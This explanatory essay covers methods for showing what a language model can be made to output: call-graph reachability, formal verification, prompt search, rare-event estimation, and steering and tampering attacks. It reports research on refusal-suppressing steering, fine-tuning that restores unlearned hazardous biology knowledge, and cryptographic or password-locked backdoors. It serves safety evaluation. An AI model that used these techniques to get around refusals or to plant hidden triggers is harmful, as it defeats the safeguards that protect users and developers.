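Researchers used a tool called Joern to build call graphs for two Python programs: asciinema, which records and replays terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which uses search engines to find a website's subdomains. In asciinema, the graph reached only 11 of 134 functions, but 113 of the 123 marked unreachable ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran.

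Four missing arrows accounted for 50 of the 113 errors. When a user tells asciinema to record or play, the program stores the matching code as a value and runs it later. The line that runs the code doesn't name it, so Joern drew no arrow, and much of the code for recording and playback appeared unreachable. Static analysis mostly erred by keeping too much code when it trimmed `mkdir` and similar programs, but in Python it can also err by removing too much.

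These error rates are not typical. The researchers chose both programs from a benchmark of five because Joern's graph disagreed with a hand-drawn one, and they wrote some of the test runs after seeing Joern's verdicts. Asciinema's own test script alone ran 86 of the 123 functions, a fairer figure that is still 70%.

The hand-drawn graph was not much better. It and Joern's graph marked the same 66 of asciinema's functions as unreachable, but 57 of those ran, so agreement between two methods may only mean that both missed the same things. Five of the six warnings that a security scanner raised in the two programs were also dismissed because of errors in Joern's graph, although all five concerned functions that ran. The researchers' rule for changing doubtful verdicts to "unknown" caught 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema but none of those five.

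Mir and colleagues used a more cautious analysis, which treats every non-private function as an entry point. But Java call graphs also have gaps, so the true share of affected packages may be higher than 1.2%.

### What could replace the map

A language model has no call graph showing which capabilities an input can reach. Recording which parts of the model run doesn't help much either, because in an ordinary network every weight takes part in every answer. The record would look the same for a question about overdrafts and a request for a fake fraud alert.

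To show that customers can't get the fake alert, the bank would have to know what the whole network does with every message they could send. It could try to prove that no message produces the alert, search for one that does, or estimate how rare such messages are.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification means trying to prove that every input in a given range produces an output in a permitted range. For example, a verifier might prove that an image classifier still recognises a stop sign if every pixel changes slightly.

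Suppose a network copies an input between 0 and 1 to two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. The simplest kind of verifier tracks only the range of each neuron, so it can show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half tightens this bound. For inputs between 0 and 0.5, the verifier can show that the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it gets the same bound for the other half. Each round of splitting halves the uncertainty but doubles the number of cases. A network with thousands of inputs may need splits along many of them at once, and the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable.

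The best tools calculate much tighter ranges and choose carefully where to split, but they still struggle with large networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 tools attempted in July 2026. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The transformer benchmark used two image models that were deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as either of them. For these image models, the tools had to prove only that the label would stay the same if each colour value changed by at most 1/255.

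(The tools may improve quickly. The one that came second was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.)

Text adds a further difficulty because nearby messages don't form a neat range of numbers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must try every input in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ messages of exactly 20 tokens. A verifier that can look inside the model might do better if the inputs have a simple structure. The paper proposes converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that is easier to prove things about. But the conversion covers only a one-layer transformer and starts with a table of every string up to a chosen length, so the table also grows exponentially with that length.

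*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for certain classes of transformer encoders, which read text without generating it, no algorithm can always decide whether some input produces a given output. An algorithm can decide this if the input length is limited, as it is in real models, but the computation may still take far too long to finish.

Even with unlimited computing power, the bank would still have to state what it wants to prove. A verifier needs a condition on numbers, such as "the score for *stop sign* is the highest", and nobody knows how to write "this is a fake fraud alert" in that form.

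### Searching for a prompt

An engineer who designs an autopilot asks which states the controls can bring an aircraft into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ask the same about language models, treating the prompt as the control. For a text $x_0$ that is already in place, the outputs reachable with at most $k$ added tokens are

$$R_k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k,\ \text{the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}$$

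This is the closest equivalent to the set of functions that a call graph reaches. The researchers explored it by searching automatically for up to ten tokens that would make a model continue a Wikipedia passage with a chosen token. They tested three models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. The token that actually came next in the article was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

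A developer therefore can't treat an output as out of reach just because the model normally gives it a tiny probability. But a capability requires much more than one token. A convincing fraud alert needs dozens of suitable tokens in a row, and the experiment doesn't show how often a short prompt can produce them.

A search can prove that an output is reachable by finding an input that produces it, but a failed search doesn't prove that the output is unreachable, because a better search might succeed. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on which outputs an input can produce, but only for a single attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. Large models contain thousands of attention heads, along with other kinds of computation, and nobody has extended the limit to a whole model.

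### Estimating what testers haven't seen

If a behaviour occurs once in a hundred million messages, a tester who samples a million will probably never see it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate probabilities too small for such sampling to reveal.

Their more successful approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

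$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{behaviour occurs on } x]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the normal probability of message $x$, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered sample. Suppose the bank's assistant fails whenever a message contains a certain word, and only then, and that the word appears in one message in 10,000. The tester draws a sample in which half the messages contain it. Each failure then counts for $0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002$, and since the assistant fails on half the sample, the estimate is the correct failure rate, $0.0001$.

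However, the tester must first find the word, which is what a red team would be trying to do. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from activations. They recorded the final activations for 65,536 inputs, split each into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial samples. This works well only if the two parts are independent.

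Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The researchers tested them on models with one, two and four layers, for single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on more than four billion random inputs for each kind of text, which is practical only for very small models.

For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this by moving through the activations in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be treated as six successive events that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to measure. This method was generally more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Recombining did better when underestimates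 counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A safety tester would probably prefer an overestimate. Both methods may also count activations that no text can produce.

Forecasts for large models have to settle for less extreme events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. They estimate this small probability for each test query and observe how it grows for the riskiest queries as the test gets bigger. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the riskiest query one would expect among $n$, they find that roughly

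$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose $-\log Q$ is 8 for 100 queries and 4 for 1,000, so that it halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. It should then be 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000. With natural logarithms, the chance that the riskiest query succeeds rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, then to 14% and 37%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could see the problem coming.

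The researchers tested this on versions of Claude with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

The forecast assumes that users will send the same kind of queries as the testers. If the bank tests the model on 900 ordinary questions, it learns something about how the model will handle 90,000 ordinary questions, but little about how it will handle a message that an attacker has optimised on a similar open-weight model. The experiments covered attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies, whereas serious attackers adapt to them.

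### Steered states that no prompt matches

Steering can bring out a behaviour without any search for a prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost never matches one that a prompt can produce, so a successful steering attack is not proof that a prompt can reach the same capability.

The proof starts from an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations. For a steered prompt $s$ and any other prompt $s'$, the researchers consider the squared distance between the resulting states:

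$$g(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(s') - \tilde h_\theta(s) \rVert^2$$

The tilde marks the steered state, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Because the network's calculations are smooth, $g$ is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. To rule out the first case, the researchers construct one set of weights for which $g$ isn't zero. Prompts can be listed one after another, so the chance that any of them gives an exact match is still zero.

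The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn at random from an ordinary distribution, and a finite number of training steps. It covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, computed as the difference between two averages. Someone could build a vector that matches a prompt's state at one token, but the steered state would almost surely differ from the prompt's at the next. The theorem doesn't cover quantized models, which round their numbers and could therefore produce exact matches. The researchers tested one quantized model and found no exact matches.

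The researchers also tested three models with between half a billion and one billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusal and another that produces an evil persona. An algorithm that works out a prompt from its activations recovered every ordinary prompt, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they made it choose the nearest tokens anyway, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

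### Why an exact match isn't necessary

The theorem doesn't show that the bank is safe. It appears to rule out customers using prompts to reproduce the activations that steering produces, but an attacker only needs a particular behaviour, whichever activations lead to it.

Suppose a model's state has just two numbers, and it answers in German whenever the first is above 2.4. Suppose also that prompts can produce only states in which both numbers are fractions. An English prompt gives the state $(1, 2)$, and steering adds $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which makes it about $(2.414, 2)$. No prompt can produce this state, because $1 + \sqrt{2}$ isn't a fraction. But prompts that give $(2.41, 2)$ or $(3, 7)$ also get an answer in German.

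The fractions fill the plane so densely that some prompt comes arbitrarily close to any steered state. But they are countable, meaning they can be listed in order, so they have no area and a vector chosen at random will almost surely miss them all. The theorem relies on prompts being countable too. Real prompts might be spread much more thinly, and perhaps none gets past 2.4. The theorem holds in both cases, so the bank can't use it to determine which one applies. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

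One of their experiments shows that a prompt can have a similar effect to steering while producing quite different activations. They put up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

They also compared steering with a simple text-only attack. On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 4% to 93% with the text attack and to 99% with steering. The text attack failed completely on a version of the same model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for changes to its activations, but steering still worked 91% of the time. These figures count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so they overstate how often the models gave useful answers. Even so, steering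 clearly worked on both models, while the text attack worked on only one.

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) searched for text that imitates steering. Akar optimised the text to bring the model's activations, just before it answers, as close as possible to the steered ones. The steering vector made models answer English questions in German. The optimised text did the same for 86.7% of 30 questions on Gemma-2-2B and 96.7% on Qwen3-1.7B. On Gemma, it was almost as effective as the vector itself, which worked 90% of the time when applied at the same positions.

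The text never matched the steered activations exactly. The distance to them fell quickly and then levelled off, as one would expect if the theorem holds and closeness is enough. The search needs access to the model's internals, but anyone can type the resulting text into a chat window. Text optimised on one model sometimes worked on others. One string made for Qwen3-1.7B produced German in 60% of cases on the larger Qwen3-4B, while one made for Gemma-2-2B worked in only 5% of cases on Gemma-2-9B.

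German is easy to elicit because a user can ask for it. The imitation was weaker for refusal, where the inputs suppressed standard refusal phrases much more often than they produced answers that a stricter judge rated harmful. How well text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector seems to depend on the behaviour.

### Tampering as a stress test

Che and colleagues test language models with stronger attacks than users can carry out through prompts, such as changing the activations or weights. If a capability stays hidden under these attacks, it should also stay hidden from people who can only type.

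They took Llama-3-8B, used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and saved each model at eight points during training. With one more model from earlier work, this gave them 65. They attacked each in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input. The other six tampered with the model, by disturbing its activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it. These are the scores for some of the best versions on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%:

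| Removal method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For every method that left the model useful, a few fine-tuning steps restored most of the lost knowledge. TAR, which trains a model to withstand tampering, appears to work much better than the others, but it left the model barely able to write fluent text.

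The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then tested a private input attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, without most of the team knowing its details. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly reliable upper estimate of what input attacks will achieve, but the five exceptions show that it isn't guaranteed.

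Milder forms of tampering helped to predict which models were most vulnerable to input attacks. Disturbing the activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks did, but only pruning and fine-tuning still did so clearly with the private attack. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst result from any input, including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and result, from 0.77 to 0.83. The 65 models were closely related, however, since all came from the same Llama model and most were snapshots of eight training runs.

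The upper estimate can be far too high. Circuit breaking looks almost useless against tampering, which brought the model's score to 66%, but the best of five input attacks raised the score only from 26% to 28%. A bank that served this model through a chat window would be much safer than the tampering result suggests, as long as nobody obtained the weights. A high score under tampering is therefore only weak evidence that customers can reach a capability, though a low score is good evidence that they can't.

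This correlation does not contradict the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, because the theorem compares the exact internal states of one model, while Che and colleagues compare success rates across many models. If training has only weakly suppressed a skill, many kinds of disturbance can overcome the suppression, and a prompt and a steering vector may do so by different routes. The theorem also does not cover fine-tuning, which supplied the upper estimate.

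The Llama model with latent adversarial training shows the risk of relying on the correlation for any single model. It was vulnerable to steering but resistant to the text attack, so its developer would have learned little about the text attack from steering tests.

### What a test result can certify

When a tester fails to get the assistant to write a fake fraud alert, what the bank can conclude depends on how the tester ran the test.

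If the bank draws 3,000 messages at random from its customers' traffic and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 100,000 messages a day, that still allows up to 100 failures daily. This bound also applies only to messages like those in the sample, and an attacker's messages will probably be different.

Prompting cannot rule out behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures, the codes that let a computer check who approved a message. Someone who trains a classifier can make it check each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer that person wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one, so a tester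 without the key could send queries for years without finding an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original.

The proof relies on forging signatures being infeasible, as does most internet security. A tester who can read the weights might notice the added check, but the researchers show that for some simple kinds of network even full access wouldn't help. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built a similar lock from transformer components and argue that a tester with full access couldn't find the input that opens it.

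Refusal training and unlearning don't create locks like these. Attackers easily defeat both, which suggests that ordinary suppression is far weaker. So these results describe a worst case, and they matter most to a bank that downloads a model from a source it doesn't know well.

Tampering with a model may reveal some capabilities that no tester could reach with prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, and fine-tuning restored the hidden skills without the password. Fine-tuning might also bypass a lock based on signatures, since it doesn't require a valid signature. But testers have to know which skill to train for. They can know this for hazardous biology, where benchmarks exist, but not for a planted behaviour that nobody suspects.

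For a known capability, a developer can certify that particular attacks failed to elicit it, and state what access, data and computing power the attackers had. For the bank's assistant, the developer might certify that the model still did no better than guessing after fine-tuning on a given amount of virology text. This would be strong evidence that customers who can only type prompts can't reach the capability, but much weaker evidence that a thief with the weights and ten times as much text couldn't.
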